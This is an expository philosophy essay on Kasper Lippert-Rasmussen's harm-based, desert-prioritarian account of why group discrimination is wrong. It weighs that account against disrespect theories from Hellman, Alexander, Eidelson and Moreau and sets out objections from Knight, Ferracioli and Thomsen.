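# Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's harm-based account of why discrimination is wrong

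## What discrimination is, and the view that its wrong lies in disrespect

Discrimination, in the sense that mainly interests moral philosophers, is treating some people worse than others because of their sex, race, religion or membership of some similar group. Nearly everyone thinks it is often a serious wrong, but philosophers disagree about why. Some locate the wrong in what the discriminator thinks, some in what the act expresses about the victim's standing, and some in the harm. The choice between these views matters most when only some of these features are present, as with a prejudice that never harms anyone, or a hiring rule that an employer adopts in good faith but that shuts out most women. The debate is recent. In 2010 the philosopher Sophia Moreau wrote that "few philosophers have written on the topic", though Anthony Sangiuliano, who quotes her in the Stanford Encyclopedia of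 Philosophy's *Discrimination*, reports that the field has matured a good deal since.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends a harm-based account of why discrimination is wrong. He is professor of political theory at Aarhus University in Denmark, where he directs a research centre on discrimination. He developed the account in two 2006 articles, *The badness of discrimination* and *Private Discrimination*, and then in a book, *Born Free and Equal?* (2014).

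### The definition

The word "discrimination" has more than one sense. In its broadest sense, to discriminate is just to differentiate, so a minimum driving age discriminates against children. In another sense, the word already means wrongful treatment. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) calls the broad sense generic discrimination and distinguishes it from group discrimination, which is differentiating between people because they are members of different socially salient groups. He holds that generic discrimination is not wrongful but that many instances of group discrimination are.

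The fullest statement of the conditions is in the article on private discrimination. X discriminates against Y when:

1. X treats Y differently from Z, or from the way X would treat Z.
2. The difference is to Y's disadvantage, or X believes that it is.
3. What suitably explains the difference is that Y and Z belong to different socially salient groups, or that X believes they do.

The disadvantage in the second condition is relative to other people, not to Y's life before the act. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a private aid agency that announces it will spend most of its money on white, middle-aged, Protestant men. Everyone else may still get something, and may be better off than if the agency had never existed, but few people would deny that the agency discriminates. So a person can gain from an act of discrimination and still be its discriminatee, the person discriminated against. This matters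 a great deal for a view that explains the wrong of discrimination by harm. The clause about belief covers X's failed attempts to favour Z. Disadvantage that X did not foresee also counts, and Lippert-Rasmussen notes that many observers think this is the most common form of discrimination.

The word "suitably" in the third condition is there to exclude coincidence. Suppose that by some oddity of nature no man lives past seventy and every woman lives at least a thousand years. A hospital that can save only one patient always picks the man, on the ground that any woman will have had centuries more life than he will. Between two men, or two women, it picks the younger. Women lose out under this practice, yet the doctors attach no importance to sex as such, and Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that they do not discriminate by sex. (He would say otherwise if male dominance were what kept people believing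 in the hospital's principle.)

The remaining condition is that the group be socially salient, meaning that perceived membership of it shapes social interactions across a wide range of contexts. Groups defined by sex, race or religion plainly qualify. Because salience depends on perceived membership, gay people in a homophobic society form a salient group even if most of them conceal their sexuality. Salience comes in degrees, since membership can matter more or less, and in more or fewer settings.

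On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, an employer who prefers applicants with green eyes is not engaging in group discrimination. The employer treats brown-eyed applicants worse because of a trait they share, but eye colour makes almost no difference anywhere else in life. Those applicants can apply to another firm, and if they learn the reason they will conclude that the employer is odd. The definition also excludes, at least for now, an insurer's use of genetic data against people with unlucky genes, which Lippert-Rasmussen would rather call unjust than discriminatory.

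Group discrimination is direct when the treatment involves representing people as members of the disadvantaged group, as when an employer ignores women who apply for top managerial posts. Indirect discrimination works through a neutral rule that disadvantages the group. An employer who hires for physical strength, and so hires few women, need not be thinking about sex. For Lippert-Rasmussen, whether he discriminates indirectly depends on why the job needs strength. If the machines are heavy only because their makers never designed them for women to operate, and male dominance explains that failure, the employer may be discriminating indirectly without being to blame.

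It is tempting to map this distinction onto the one between deliberate and accidental discrimination, but the two cut across each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has examples of both mismatches. A manager with an unconscious bias against women discriminates directly without intending to, because a representation of the applicant as a woman drives the decision. A misogynist who fires everyone under five foot ten, knowing whom the rule will mostly catch, discriminates indirectly and on purpose. (A criterion that matched group membership perfectly would fit neither description well, and Lippert-Rasmussen has since given that case a name of its own, non-direct discrimination.)

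### Does the definition already presuppose a theory of the wrong?

The three conditions do not entail that group discrimination is wrong. Treating one person better than another is not wrong in itself, and neither is sorting people by a salient group. Lippert-Rasmussen borrows the example of prison guards who temporarily separate prisoners by race during a race riot. He also keeps the definition neutral because, if "discrimination" meant wrongful treatment, nobody could meaningfully ask whether all discrimination is wrong, a question many scholars have asked. The 2014 book moves slightly toward the everyday use of the word, which implies wrongdoing. It adds the condition that the act must belong to a widespread pattern of such acts that makes it harmful or disrespectful, so that meeting the definition is "a good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness".

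Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher at the University of Virginia who holds one of the rival views, doubts that Lippert-Rasmussen can define discrimination without relying on a view about what makes it wrong. In *Born Free and Equal?*, a review of the book, Hellman (2014) compares an employer who rejects Jane for her freckles with one who rejects Jane for being a woman. Lippert-Rasmussen counts only the second as discrimination, and Hellman asks what justifies the distinction if not such a view. She suspects that discrimination is what Ronald Dworkin called an interpretive concept, one whose boundaries people can draw only by arguing over the values behind it. If she is right, an account of discrimination should reverse his order and start with agreed paradigms such as racial segregation in the United States, work out why they were wrong, and use the answer to decide what else counts as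 discrimination.

Lippert-Rasmussen can defend the requirement of social salience by appealing to usage rather than a moral theory. Almost every group on whose behalf people complain of discrimination is socially salient, and the word seems out of place in the green-eyes case. But usage does not always support him. In *Born Free and Equal?*, another review of the book, Ferracioli describes a search committee chair who passes over the slightly better candidate because he feels uncomfortable around people with attached ear lobes. She thinks the candidate has plainly suffered discrimination, whether or not the group is socially salient. The 2014 refinement also makes Hellman's point harder to escape, because anyone who chooses conditions by how well they indicate wrongness must already have some idea of where wrongness lies.

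So the objection has force as a point about method, but it does less damage to Lippert-Rasmussen's later argument, because he does not use his definition to excuse anyone. He grants that an idiosyncratic employer can act as badly as a racist one, and from as corrupt a character, and he finds it very hard to see how social salience could matter morally in its own right. If the freckles case falls outside the definition, on his view the same standard still applies to it.

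### Three families of account

Why, then, is group discrimination wrong when it is wrong? *Born Free and Equal?* considers three kinds of answer, and each has a generic form:

- **Mental-state accounts:** discrimination is wrong, when it is, because of an objectionable belief, attitude or way of deliberating in the discriminator.
- **Objective-meaning accounts:** discrimination is wrong, when it is, because of what the act expresses, whatever the agent thinks.
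- **Harm-based accounts:** discrimination is wrong, when it is, because it makes people worse off than they would be in a suitable alternative situation. Lippert-Rasmussen's own version gives extra weight to harm that falls on people who are badly off or deserving.

The best-known accounts in the first two families are also disrespect accounts. On these accounts, discrimination is wrong because it involves a failure to respect the moral status of the person discriminated against, either in the agent's mind or in the act's meaning.

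Disrespect theorists can accept that harm makes a lot of discrimination wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that Alexander and Eidelson, the two main mental-state theorists below, do. Disrespect theorists need only find some cases that harm cannot explain, while anyone who wants harm to be the whole explanation has to deal with every such case. Partly for this reason, pluralism has gained ground. Moreau, for instance, now argues that discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in several separate ways: by keeping their group subordinate, by restricting their freedom to make choices without their group membership weighing on them, or by denying them goods they need to participate as equals. Lippert-Rasmussen himself, who in 2025 lists harm, disrespect and unequal social relations as the three main accounts, calls the prospects of any single-factor theory "bleak".

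### The wrong in the discriminator's mind

A case from Hellman's review shows why so many people think something other than harm makes discrimination wrong. If a city with no obligation to provide public swimming pools closes them to save money, nobody has a complaint of discrimination. Now suppose the city closes them because its officials refuse to run them on an integrated basis. The same people lose access to the pools in both cases, but only the second closure looks like wrongful discrimination, and the obvious difference is the officials' reason.

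(One might wonder whether the closure even meets the first condition of the definition, given that Black and white residents alike lose the pools. Lippert-Rasmussen has a reply to a similar puzzle, in which someone gives equal rewards to two people of very unequal merit because the less deserving one belongs to his own group. The unequal treatment there lies in his unequal readiness to reward them. By the same reasoning, the officials are unequally ready to let the two groups swim.)

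Larry Alexander (1992), in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong*, gave the mental-state view its classic form. He thinks most wrongful discrimination is wrong because of its consequences, but he makes an exception for treatment that reflects a judgment that some types of people have less moral worth than others. Biases of that sort, he wrote, are "intrinsically morally wrong because they reflect incorrect moral judgments", however small or large their effects. His example is the Nazis' bias against Jews, which rested on the false idea that Jews were worth less than "Aryans".

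This can be read in several ways. The fault could be that the judgment is false, that it is false about how people compare with each other, or, if the word "clearly" adds anything, that it is also irrational, given how much evidence the Nazis had against it. Lippert-Rasmussen examines each reading separately. A bigot's victim can object to the bigot's judgment as well as to its effects, and on every reading the view accounts for this, while a tally of effects seems to miss it. Alexander later gave the view up, but others still look for the wrong in the agent's attitudes. Garcia (2018), in *Wrongful Racial Discrimination in Moral Analysis*, argues that wrongful racial discrimination is discriminatory behaviour tainted by someone's racist attitudes.

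Alexander's version doesn't account for the many discriminators who hold no theory about anybody's moral worth, some of whom would sincerely say that everyone is equal. Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, accounts for them by locating the fault in how discriminators deliberate rather than in what they believe. He argues that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it manifests disrespect for the personhood of the people it disfavours, and he distinguishes equality and autonomy as two facets of personhood that call for respect.

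According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, respecting someone as an equal on this account requires making an effort to find out what their interests are, treating those interests as reasons for or against acting, and giving them presumptively the same weight as anyone else's. An employer who fires a woman because she is a woman wrongly treats her sex as a reason to discount her interests. He can do this without hating women or thinking them inferior, since it is enough that he is indifferent to their interests or never asks about them. The pool officials fail in the same way if they gave less weight to Black residents' interest in swimming, even if they would have endorsed racial equality. Frej Klem Thomsen, who rejects the disrespect account, thinks this is its most charitable form. In *No Disrespect* he states it as the claim that what makes discrimination bad is a failure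 of weighing: the victim's moral status gives the discriminator certain reasons, and the discriminator counts them for less than they are worth.

### The wrong in what the act expresses

Hellman agrees that the pool closure is wrong and that harm does not explain why, but she does not think the officials' aims explain it either. In *It's Not the Thought That Counts* (2005), she argues that people who appeal to intention confuse whether the act was wrong with whether the agent deserves blame. Intention bears on blame. An agent can also classify people without intending to. Orchestras audition players behind a screen because even a well-meaning director who is on guard against bias can hear a performance differently when he knows the player's sex. A director who marks women down in this way has classified by sex, even if he did not intend to.

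In her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, Hellman argues that such a classification is wrong because it demeans. To demean someone, an act must express that the person is not of equal moral worth, and the agent must be in a superior position, with enough power or status to put the person down. What an act expresses is a public matter that depends on the best interpretation of the act in its setting, and above all on the history of the trait. Firing a woman for being a woman demeans her because employers have long used sex to deny women equal standing at work. Firing her for the number of syllables in her surname would be bizarre and perhaps unfair, but it would not demean her, since that trait has no such history. An employee who despises his boss's religion cannot demean the boss in the same way, because he is not in a superior position. An act can be demeaning even if no one feels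 humiliated or loses an opportunity.

Marriage law is the example that best suits the theory. Some American states gave same-sex couples all the rights and duties of married couples and withheld only the word "marriage". Critics objected that the state was sending a message that these couples were inferior. That complaint is hard to explain by any loss of legal benefits, and it does not seem to depend on what each legislator privately thought. Racial segregation also fits the theory. On an objective-meaning account, it was wrongful discrimination because it marked Black people as inferior.

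The two kinds of disrespect account give different answers if we change the pool case slightly. Suppose the officials close the pools out of racial hostility but cite budgetary reasons that nobody ever doubts. A mental-state theorist can condemn the closure, while an objective-meaning theorist has much weaker grounds for doing so. Suppose instead that the officials really do close the pools for budgetary reasons, but do so the week after a court orders the city to integrate them. The officials act without racial hostility, but the closure may still express contempt to anyone who knows the town's history.

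In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon argues that an agent's reasons do not generally affect whether an act is permissible. Someone who rescues a drowning swimmer in the hope of a reward acts permissibly, though for a poor reason. Scanlon thinks discrimination is an exception. Employers have wide discretion over whom to dismiss, but a dismissal that would be permissible for business reasons becomes impermissible when the reason is that the employee is a woman. Hellman lists Scanlon's account beside her own as one that grounds the wrong in the meaning of the act, but her theory does not depend on the agent's actual reasons. For Scanlon, those reasons still matter to whether the dismissal was wrong, because he takes an act's meaning to be its significance for the people involved, given the reasons the agent acted on.

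## Lippert-Rasmussen's account: harm weighted by need and desert

Lippert-Rasmussen's own explanation starts from the claim that group discrimination is not wrong in itself. If anything in his definition made it wrong, it would have to be that membership of a socially salient group explains the treatment. To test whether this matters, he compares discrimination against Danish citizens of Arab descent with otherwise similar treatment of people with an ancestor from Inverness. Actual racial discrimination usually brings far more hatred and harm, but if these were the same in both cases, he cannot see why the treatment of the Arab Danes would be worse.

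Lippert-Rasmussen also rejects the weaker claim that it is always better, even if not always required, to treat people according to their individual traits than according to their group. On this claim, guards who separate prisoners by race during a riot do nothing wrong, but they would do better to go by each prisoner's character. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that guards who are bad enough at judging character will separate the wrong people more often than if they had gone by race. Some people also want others to treat them as members of a group. Members of a religious minority, for example, may prefer food cooked by their religion's rules to food that suits their individual tastes.

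Lippert-Rasmussen's hardest case for anyone who thinks discrimination is wrong in itself is a philanthropist who gives away everything he owns, but gives less to some people because of their group. Even those people end up better off than if he had kept his money, as he was entitled to. A libertarian can hardly say that he violated their rights. A Kantian cannot say that he treated them as mere means, since he cares about their welfare, though less than other people's. An egalitarian cannot say that such giving is always bad, because the people he favours may have been worse off before. He might even favour one group only because he knows that other philanthropists favour the rest.

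Lippert-Rasmussen notes that the libertarian part of this argument is less secure than it looks. Many people think that parents who do more for their children than morality requires must still treat them equally. If the same is true of gifts to strangers, the philanthropist may act wrongly even though he owed nobody anything. Still, the case makes it hard to hold that discrimination is wrong in itself, as some ethicists think killing an innocent person is.

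### Arneson's principle

On the generic harm-based account, discrimination is wrong because it leaves people worse off, rather than wrong in itself. But if every loss made an act wrong, all affirmative action would be wrong, however much good it did, as Knight (2017) points out in *Discrimination and Equality of Opportunity*. The account must therefore include a way to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

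Lippert-Rasmussen takes one from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who proposed it in a 1999 article on egalitarianism and responsibility. Arneson's principle tells us to maximise moral value. The moral value of giving someone a benefit, or of sparing them a loss, is greater:

1. the more well-being is at stake for that person;
2. the lower the person's lifetime expectation of well-being was beforehand;
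3. the more the person deserves the benefit.

Giving extra weight to people who are badly off is prioritarianism, and weighting by what people deserve as well makes it desert-prioritarianism. How badly off someone is gets judged over their whole life, so a rich heir having a miserable year does not get priority over someone who has been poor since birth.

Utilitarians also aim to maximise a sum of well-being, but they don't weight it, so who gets a given amount matters to them only indirectly. Desert-prioritarians count the same amount for more when it goes to someone badly off and deserving. Desert-prioritarianism leaves open what well-being is, which could include perfectionist goods, such as developing one's abilities, as well as pleasure or satisfied desires.

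Under desert-prioritarianism, equal distributions tend to be better, but equality has no value in itself. An unequal distribution can be better if redistributing would waste resources or weaken incentives, or if some people get more well-being out of the same resources. It is never better to make some people worse off when nobody gains, unless doing so changes what people deserve.

Knight describes a planning officer who discriminates by refusing permission for a Hindu temple that the town could easily accommodate. The local Hindus have better opportunities for welfare than their neighbours, so the refusal makes the town more equal. Shlomi Segall thinks discrimination is bad only when it upsets equality of opportunity for welfare, so he has no ground for calling this refusal bad. A desert-prioritarian can call it bad because the Hindus lose something and nobody gains.

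### One job, two applicants

Suppose an employer has one job to give, and the job is worth 10 units of well-being to either of two applicants, Y and Z. Y belongs to a group that most employers avoid and has had a worse life, so a benefit to Y gets a priority weight of 1.5, while a benefit to Z gets 1.0. To find the moral value of hiring someone, multiply the well-being by the priority weight and then by a weight for desert. (Multiplying is only the simplest way to combine the three factors, and Arneson's wording does not require it.)

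| | Value of hiring Y | Value of hiring Z |
|---|---|---|
| No weights, as for a utilitarian | 10 | 10 |
| Y worse off, desert equal | 10 × 1.5 = 15 | 10 × 1.0 = 10 |
| Y worse off, Y's desert weight halved | 10 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 7.5 | 10 × 1.0 = 10 |

If the candidates are equally deserving, an employer who rejects Y because of Y's group secures 10 and forgoes 15, a shortfall of 5, while an employer who prefers Y for that reason secures 15 and forgoes 10. Lippert-Rasmussen uses this difference to explain why affirmative action differs morally from ordinary discrimination. Both treat people differently because of their group, but affirmative action tends to favour people who are worse off and no less deserving, while ordinary discrimination almost always harms people who are worse off. According to Bengtson's *Is Discrimination Harmful?* (forthcoming), Lippert-Rasmussen's 2014 book adds that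 if resources do less good the more of them a person already has, ordinary discrimination will often destroy more well-being even without a priority weight.

Hiring affects not only the applicants but also customers and colleagues, who lose when someone does a job badly. Maximising moral value will therefore usually mean matching people's qualifications to their jobs. Turning away an unqualified applicant is thus not normally wrong, even if the unqualified were a socially salient group.

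On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, discrimination against a well-off group can be wrong, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that the account seems to rule this out. If the employer rejects Z out of prejudice and leaves the job empty, 10 units are lost and nothing is gained. The temple case has the same structure. The account does imply that the same loss matters less when it falls on someone better off.

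The last row of the table shows that the result depends on desert. If Y's desert weight is only 0.5, hiring Z maximises moral value, even if the employer chooses Z out of contempt for Y's group. The size of the priority weight also matters. Suppose the job were worth 12 units to Z and 10 to Y, with desert equal again. A priority weight of 1.5 would favour Y, by 15 to 12, but a weight of 1.1 would favour Z, by 12 to 11. Lippert-Rasmussen does not specify the weights. He calls desert-prioritarianism a family of principles and thinks people can set the weights only roughly and by intuition. The account therefore gives clear answers when all the factors support the same verdict, as they do in most familiar discrimination, but often gives no definite answer when they conflict.

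### Why groups matter if only harm counts

Lippert-Rasmussen gives two reasons for having a special concept for harm that people suffer because of their group, though such a concept may seem odd if harm is what matters.

Lippert-Rasmussen thinks stigma may be the worst harm distinctive to discrimination. The sociologist Erving Goffman described it as reducing someone "from a whole and usual person to a tainted, discounted one". Unlike one person's pain, which hurts others only if they care about that person, stigma can spread to people who have never met the victim and do not care about her. When someone treats a Black American as tainted for being Black, other Black Americans become more likely to be seen that way too. If an employer despises one applicant for having green eyes, other green-eyed people are unlikely to suffer for it.

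The other reason is that the harms accumulate. In a society otherwise free of discrimination, a prejudiced employer denies one applicant a job, but a fair employer would also have had to reject someone. The harm specific to discrimination arises when many employers do the same thing. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that each further act does little harm until the number of acts against a person reaches some threshold, after which the harm rises steeply. Some single acts might even help their victims. If a society harshly punishes people for mixing across group lines, an employer who rejects a minority applicant may spare her that punishment.

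Lippert-Rasmussen applies the principle to sets of acts as well as single acts. If no single employer in a city could have produced more moral value by hiring differently, but the employers together could have produced far more, then on his view what they do together is wrong.

It is less clear what this implies for each employer. Someone whose refusal makes no noticeable difference can ask why he is responsible for the whole pattern, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as a serious problem for the account. Lippert-Rasmussen cites Derek Parfit's argument that membership in a wrongful set can make an otherwise innocent act wrong, but he does not defend it in detail. He later raised a similar problem for Moreau in *Moreau on Discrimination* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2020), his comments on her book *Faces of Inequality*. There he compares discriminatory acts with his own flight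 to a workshop in Toronto. Everyone can agree that global warming is objectionable without agreeing that each flight is wrong, so he asks Moreau how she gets from objectionable practices to wrongful individual acts. He needs an answer too, since much of the harm his own account relies on comes from practices.

### Is there anything special about the wrong?

The philosopher Matt Cavanagh objects that explanations based on an ideal of equality miss what is distinctively wrong with discrimination. The same objection seems to apply to desert-prioritarianism, because on that view discrimination is wrong for the same basic reason as any other act that produces less moral value than it could have.

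Lippert-Rasmussen replies that "distinctively wrong" could mean two things. If it means that discrimination violates a basic moral principle of its own, the objection begs the question. If it means that discrimination causes kinds of harm that other wrongs do not, he can agree that it is distinctively wrong, since shame about one's social identity and the sense that others regard one as inferior are such harms. He adds that Cavanagh's account faces the same objection, because Cavanagh thinks discrimination is wrong when it shows unwarranted contempt, and people can show each other unwarranted contempt without discriminating. The reply seems right, and it also applies to most of the disrespect accounts.

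A related worry is that the account gives no special weight to harm suffered by discriminatees, even though their harm seems to count most if harm is what makes discrimination wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen denies that it counts most. He doubts that we would be relieved if a majority discriminated against one ethnic minority and we then discovered that all the harm had fallen on a different minority, one that the majority does not discriminate against.

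Many people think it is less bad if the costs of discrimination fall on the person who practises it. Desert explains why, since wrongful discriminators are presumably less deserving. Lippert-Rasmussen counts this in favour of desert-prioritarianism over prioritarianism without desert.

The example of the two minorities supports a claim about how bad the discrimination is, but it does not settle who has a complaint against the majority. In his 2025 book, Lippert-Rasmussen says that people subjected to group discrimination are often wronged, and that this bears on whether the act is permissible. It is not obvious how a sum of moral value could account for this, because such a sum counts a person's loss in the same way whether or not that person was the target.

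### Discrimination that maximises moral value

Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that, on his account, discrimination is permissible, and even required, whenever it maximises moral value. He considers cases where someone discriminated against gains because adversity strengthens her will to succeed, and cases where the benefits to other people outweigh her loss. He says the act need not be wrong in such cases, though the discriminator may still be at fault. He may be blameworthy because he had every reason to expect harm, or he may have a character that also leads him to discriminate when it does not maximise moral value.

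Knight designed a case to block this reply. Two applicants are equally qualified, equally well off and equally deserving, and differ only in religion. An employer makes sure that moral value will be the same whichever of them she hires, and then rejects one for his religion. Knight thinks that she acts wrongly and that a desert-prioritarian cannot criticise even her character. He proposes adding a second principle, formal equality of opportunity, which requires employers to judge applicants only on what is relevant to the job. Under this principle, the employer should have flipped a coin. The principle would apply only where it does not conflict with maximising moral value, which would leave room for affirmative action.

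Knight's objection stands when one employer breaks one tie, but it is weaker if many employers break ties against the same religion. Its members would then lose every close contest and would soon be worse off than other people. Together, the decisions would fail to maximise moral value, even if each one maximised it on its own.

A harder test is a case in which laws barring women from certain work are needed to maximise moral value. Lippert-Rasmussen first points out that someone who thinks discrimination would be permissible in very different circumstances can still think it gravely wrong in ours, and may condemn it more strongly than someone who thinks it mildly wrong in all circumstances. If men were better off than women, he says, their gains from such laws would have to exceed women's losses by enough to overcome the priority weight. If men were worse off, he does not find it so implausible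 that a large enough gain to them could justify the laws. He argues that to reject this, one would seem to need an absolute prohibition on discrimination, and few people think that moral prohibitions are absolute.

Ferracioli is not persuaded. She imagines a society that bars women from full-time work, and as a result children, elderly people and people with disabilities get better care and lead better lives. If the benefits were large enough, Lippert-Rasmussen would have to say that the ban is morally required. She thinks it would be wrong whatever the benefits, and that his account needs a constraint against treating anyone as a second-class citizen. A defender could point out that the harms include stigma and lost opportunities for half the population, which makes the ban much harder to justify. This makes Ferracioli's scenario less likely, but still possible. Knight's extra principle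 would not supply the constraint she wants, since it is overridden whenever it conflicts with maximising moral value.

Lippert-Rasmussen's argument about absolute prohibitions applies to Ferracioli's version of the constraint, but not to a weaker version under which such a ban is wrong unless the alternative is catastrophic. Someone who holds the weaker version can reject the ban in her example without claiming that nothing could ever justify it.

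### What desert does in the account

Larry Alexander pointed out to Lippert-Rasmussen that bringing in desert threatens to make the account circular. What a person deserves depends partly on whether she acts rightly, but on this account, whether she acts rightly depends partly on what people deserve, including what she deserves herself. To work out whether discriminating would be wrong, an employer would need to know how much his own losses count, and that depends on whether discriminating would be wrong.

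Lippert-Rasmussen says that one can avoid the circularity by holding, as many people do, that what someone deserves depends wholly on their past conduct. This works, but it has a drawback he does not mention. If only conduct before an act counts when we judge it, then the losses of a first-time discriminator count in full. Harm to discriminators gets less weight only if they have discriminated before.

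It would be easy to take all this to mean that discrimination is wrong because people do not get what they deserve. Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Is discrimination wrong because it is undeserved?*, attacks that view, which he calls the Simple Desert Account. Its defenders hold that a mismatch between what people deserve and what they get is integral to discrimination, and that such a mismatch is wrong. He challenges the claim that the mismatch is integral, by describing wrongful discrimination that brings people closer to what they deserve:

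- The discriminatee may be a serial discriminator herself, who arguably deserves the same treatment.
- The person whom the discriminator favours may deserve more than she has.
- The discriminator may have had a worse life than she deserves. By discriminating, she becomes less deserving, and so what she has comes closer to what she deserves.

None of these cases refutes desert-prioritarianism, because desert plays a different role in it. Desert affects how much a benefit or loss counts, but on Lippert-Rasmussen's view extra benefits always increase moral value, whoever gets them. Suppose an employer rejects the undeserving Y from the last row of the table and hires nobody. On the Simple Desert Account, there may be nothing to object to if Y did not deserve the job. On desert-prioritarianism, the rejection still causes a loss of 7.5 units and no gain. Bringing a person's life down to the level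 she deserves adds nothing to the sum.

### One value or three?

Moreau contrasts her pluralist theory with Lippert-Rasmussen's account, which she takes to be monist. A monist thinks that a single feature, at the most basic level, makes every wrongful act of discrimination wrong. Utilitarianism is monist in this sense. Lippert-Rasmussen disputes that his account is, because it has three basic features (welfare, priority for the badly off and desert), and he says that none of them reduces to another. He also denies ever assuming that a good account must be monist. In his 2014 book, he allows that harm-based accounts may be incomplete and that fairness may also play a role.

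Lippert-Rasmussen then asks what makes Moreau a pluralist. She says her three wrongs (subordination, restricted freedom and the denial of basic goods) are united because each is a way of failing to treat people as equals. He argues that someone could just as well say that discrimination wrongs people by depriving them of friendship, achievement or knowledge, and that these losses are united because each sets back a person's interests. He sees no reason why Moreau's theory would be pluralist and this one would not. Moreau answers that such lists do not explain why their items belong on them, and he replies that someone could supply the explanation. By the end he says he no longer sees clearly what monists and pluralists disagree about, or why the disagreement matters.

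The three features of Lippert-Rasmussen's account do not work like Moreau's three wrongs, each of which is enough to wrong someone without the other two. On his account, how badly off a person is only affects how much a gain or loss counts, so it cannot make an act wrong unless someone gains or loses something. Desert is slightly more independent, since he allows that an act can be wrong because it makes people less deserving. But if an act of discrimination changes nobody's well-being and nobody's desert, desert-prioritarianism gives no reason to call it wrong.

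## Can discrimination be wrong when it harms no one?

Disrespect theorists think that discrimination can be wrong even if it doesn't change anyone's well-being or what anyone deserves. If they are right, the harm-based account is at best incomplete. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that disrespect explains the wrong of discrimination less well than it seems to, and that in many harmless cases we object to the agent rather than the act.

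### Discrimination without a judgment of worth

Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a job applicant who, on the same evidence, is more willing to believe that a company will succeed if men run it than if women do. His bias concerns business prospects, and he might even think women are morally superior. Another applicant does not want a female boss, but this aversion does not rest on a view about whose interests count for more. If disrespect means underestimating someone's moral status, neither applicant necessarily disrespects women.

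Eidelson's version covers more cases, because people can discount others' interests without holding any belief about their worth. But an aversion to people need not involve discounting their interests either. In *No Disrespect*, Thomsen says he might prefer to avoid racists and snobs, but hopes he would not give their interests less weight as a result.

None of this refutes someone like Alexander, who thought most wrongful discrimination is wrong because of its consequences. So Lippert-Rasmussen turns to the cases that best fit a disrespect account, where someone treats people worse because he judges them to be worth less.

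### Three readings of Alexander

Alexander held that such treatment is intrinsically wrong because it reflects an incorrect moral judgment. On the simplest reading, the act is wrong because the judgment is false. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that this reading puts a sexist man who favours men on a par with an oppressed woman who favours men because she has come to believe in their superiority.

Lippert-Rasmussen's main argument compares two versions of a case in which X wrongly treats Y worse than Z. In one version X falsely believes, through no fault of his own, that Y is very undeserving and Z very deserving, and in the other he has no such belief. Lippert-Rasmussen is inclined to think the two acts equally wrong. But if the belief makes any difference, he says, it makes the act less bad, because X at least thought Y deserved little. So the false belief cannot be what makes the act wrong.

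One could object that desert is not the same as basic moral worth. I can think you deserve little because of what you have done without denying that your interests count. Lippert-Rasmussen uses desert because Alexander left open the possibility that virtuous people have greater moral worth than vicious ones. A Kantian, who thinks all persons have equal worth whatever they do, can set the argument aside.

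Another pair of cases does not depend on desert. Suppose that animals and humans have equal moral status, and that two scientists perform the same painful experiments on animals for a small benefit to humans. The first justifiably but falsely believes that animals have lower status, while the second knows that they are equals. If either acts worse, it is surely the second. Eidelson replies that both scientists disrespect the animals by giving their interests too little weight, and that the second also shows contempt.

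Lippert-Rasmussen tests the claim about contempt by describing two experimenters who both justifiably but falsely believe that one group of people matters less than another. The first experiments on the group she thinks matters less, and the second on the group she thinks matters more. Thomsen reports that Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that the second experimenter acts more wrongly, even though only she shows contempt. This counts against Eidelson's view of contempt but not against his main claim, since both experimenters give their victims too little weight.

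Perhaps the act is wrong because it involves a false judgment about how people compare. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this reading fails for the same reason as the simplest one, since X's mistake about Y and Z was already about how they compare.

On the remaining reading, the judgment must be irrational as well as false, as the Nazis' judgment was. Suppose a sexist thinks that women are worth less than men, but wrongly believes that a particular woman is exceptionally virtuous and so ranks her above a particular man. She does outrank him, so the sexist's comparison is correct, though he reached it irrationally. This seems no more respectful than if he had ranked her lower. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that on this reading the irrationality matters rather than the falsehood. But irrationality is not a moral fault in itself, since someone who keeps trusting a friend against the evidence may be a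 better friend for it.

Lippert-Rasmussen draws a more cautious conclusion about irrationality that comes from hatred. The hatred may make the act wrong, or it may show only a bad character. To support the second view, he describes a professor who denies a colleague a sabbatical because he irrationally believes that women are worth less than men. Unknown to him, she has a long history of misconduct and ought not to get the sabbatical. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that the professor did the right thing from a bad motive. This offers an alternative to the last reading of Alexander but does not refute it.

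### What must an act express?

Objective-meaning accounts avoid all these cases, because what an act expresses does not depend on what the agent believes. Lippert-Rasmussen objects that Hellman faces a dilemma about what the act must express. If it must express that someone has less moral worth, her theory leaves out much of what she wants to condemn. A law that withholds the word "marriage" from same-sex couples may express that their unions are inferior, but probably not that gay people have less moral worth. If a milder message is enough, the theory covers such laws but no longer rests on a principle that nearly everyone accepts. Hellman calls this "an insightful critique". She could defend a milder principle, such as that the state must not rank its citizens' relationships, but she would have to argue for it.

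Lippert-Rasmussen has since noted, in *Wrongful Discrimination Without Equal, Basic Moral Status*, that Peter Singer and others have given strong reasons to doubt that all people are moral equals. If they are not, failing to treat them as equals cannot be what makes discrimination wrong.

### Judging the agent instead of the act

Thomsen thinks the disrespect account owes much of its appeal to a confusion between two claims, which he calls the strong and weak theses. The strong thesis is that disrespect is a pro tanto reason against an act, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. The weak thesis is that disrespect shows a bad character or makes the agent blameworthy, but does not affect whether the act is permissible. The disrespect account needs the strong thesis, but the weak thesis explains many of the same intuitions. The weak thesis also explains why we judge some disrespectful people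 more harshly than others. We hardly blame someone who misjudges others' moral status because the available evidence is misleading. We blame her more if animosity shaped her belief, and most if she knows that the others are her equals and discounts their interests anyway.

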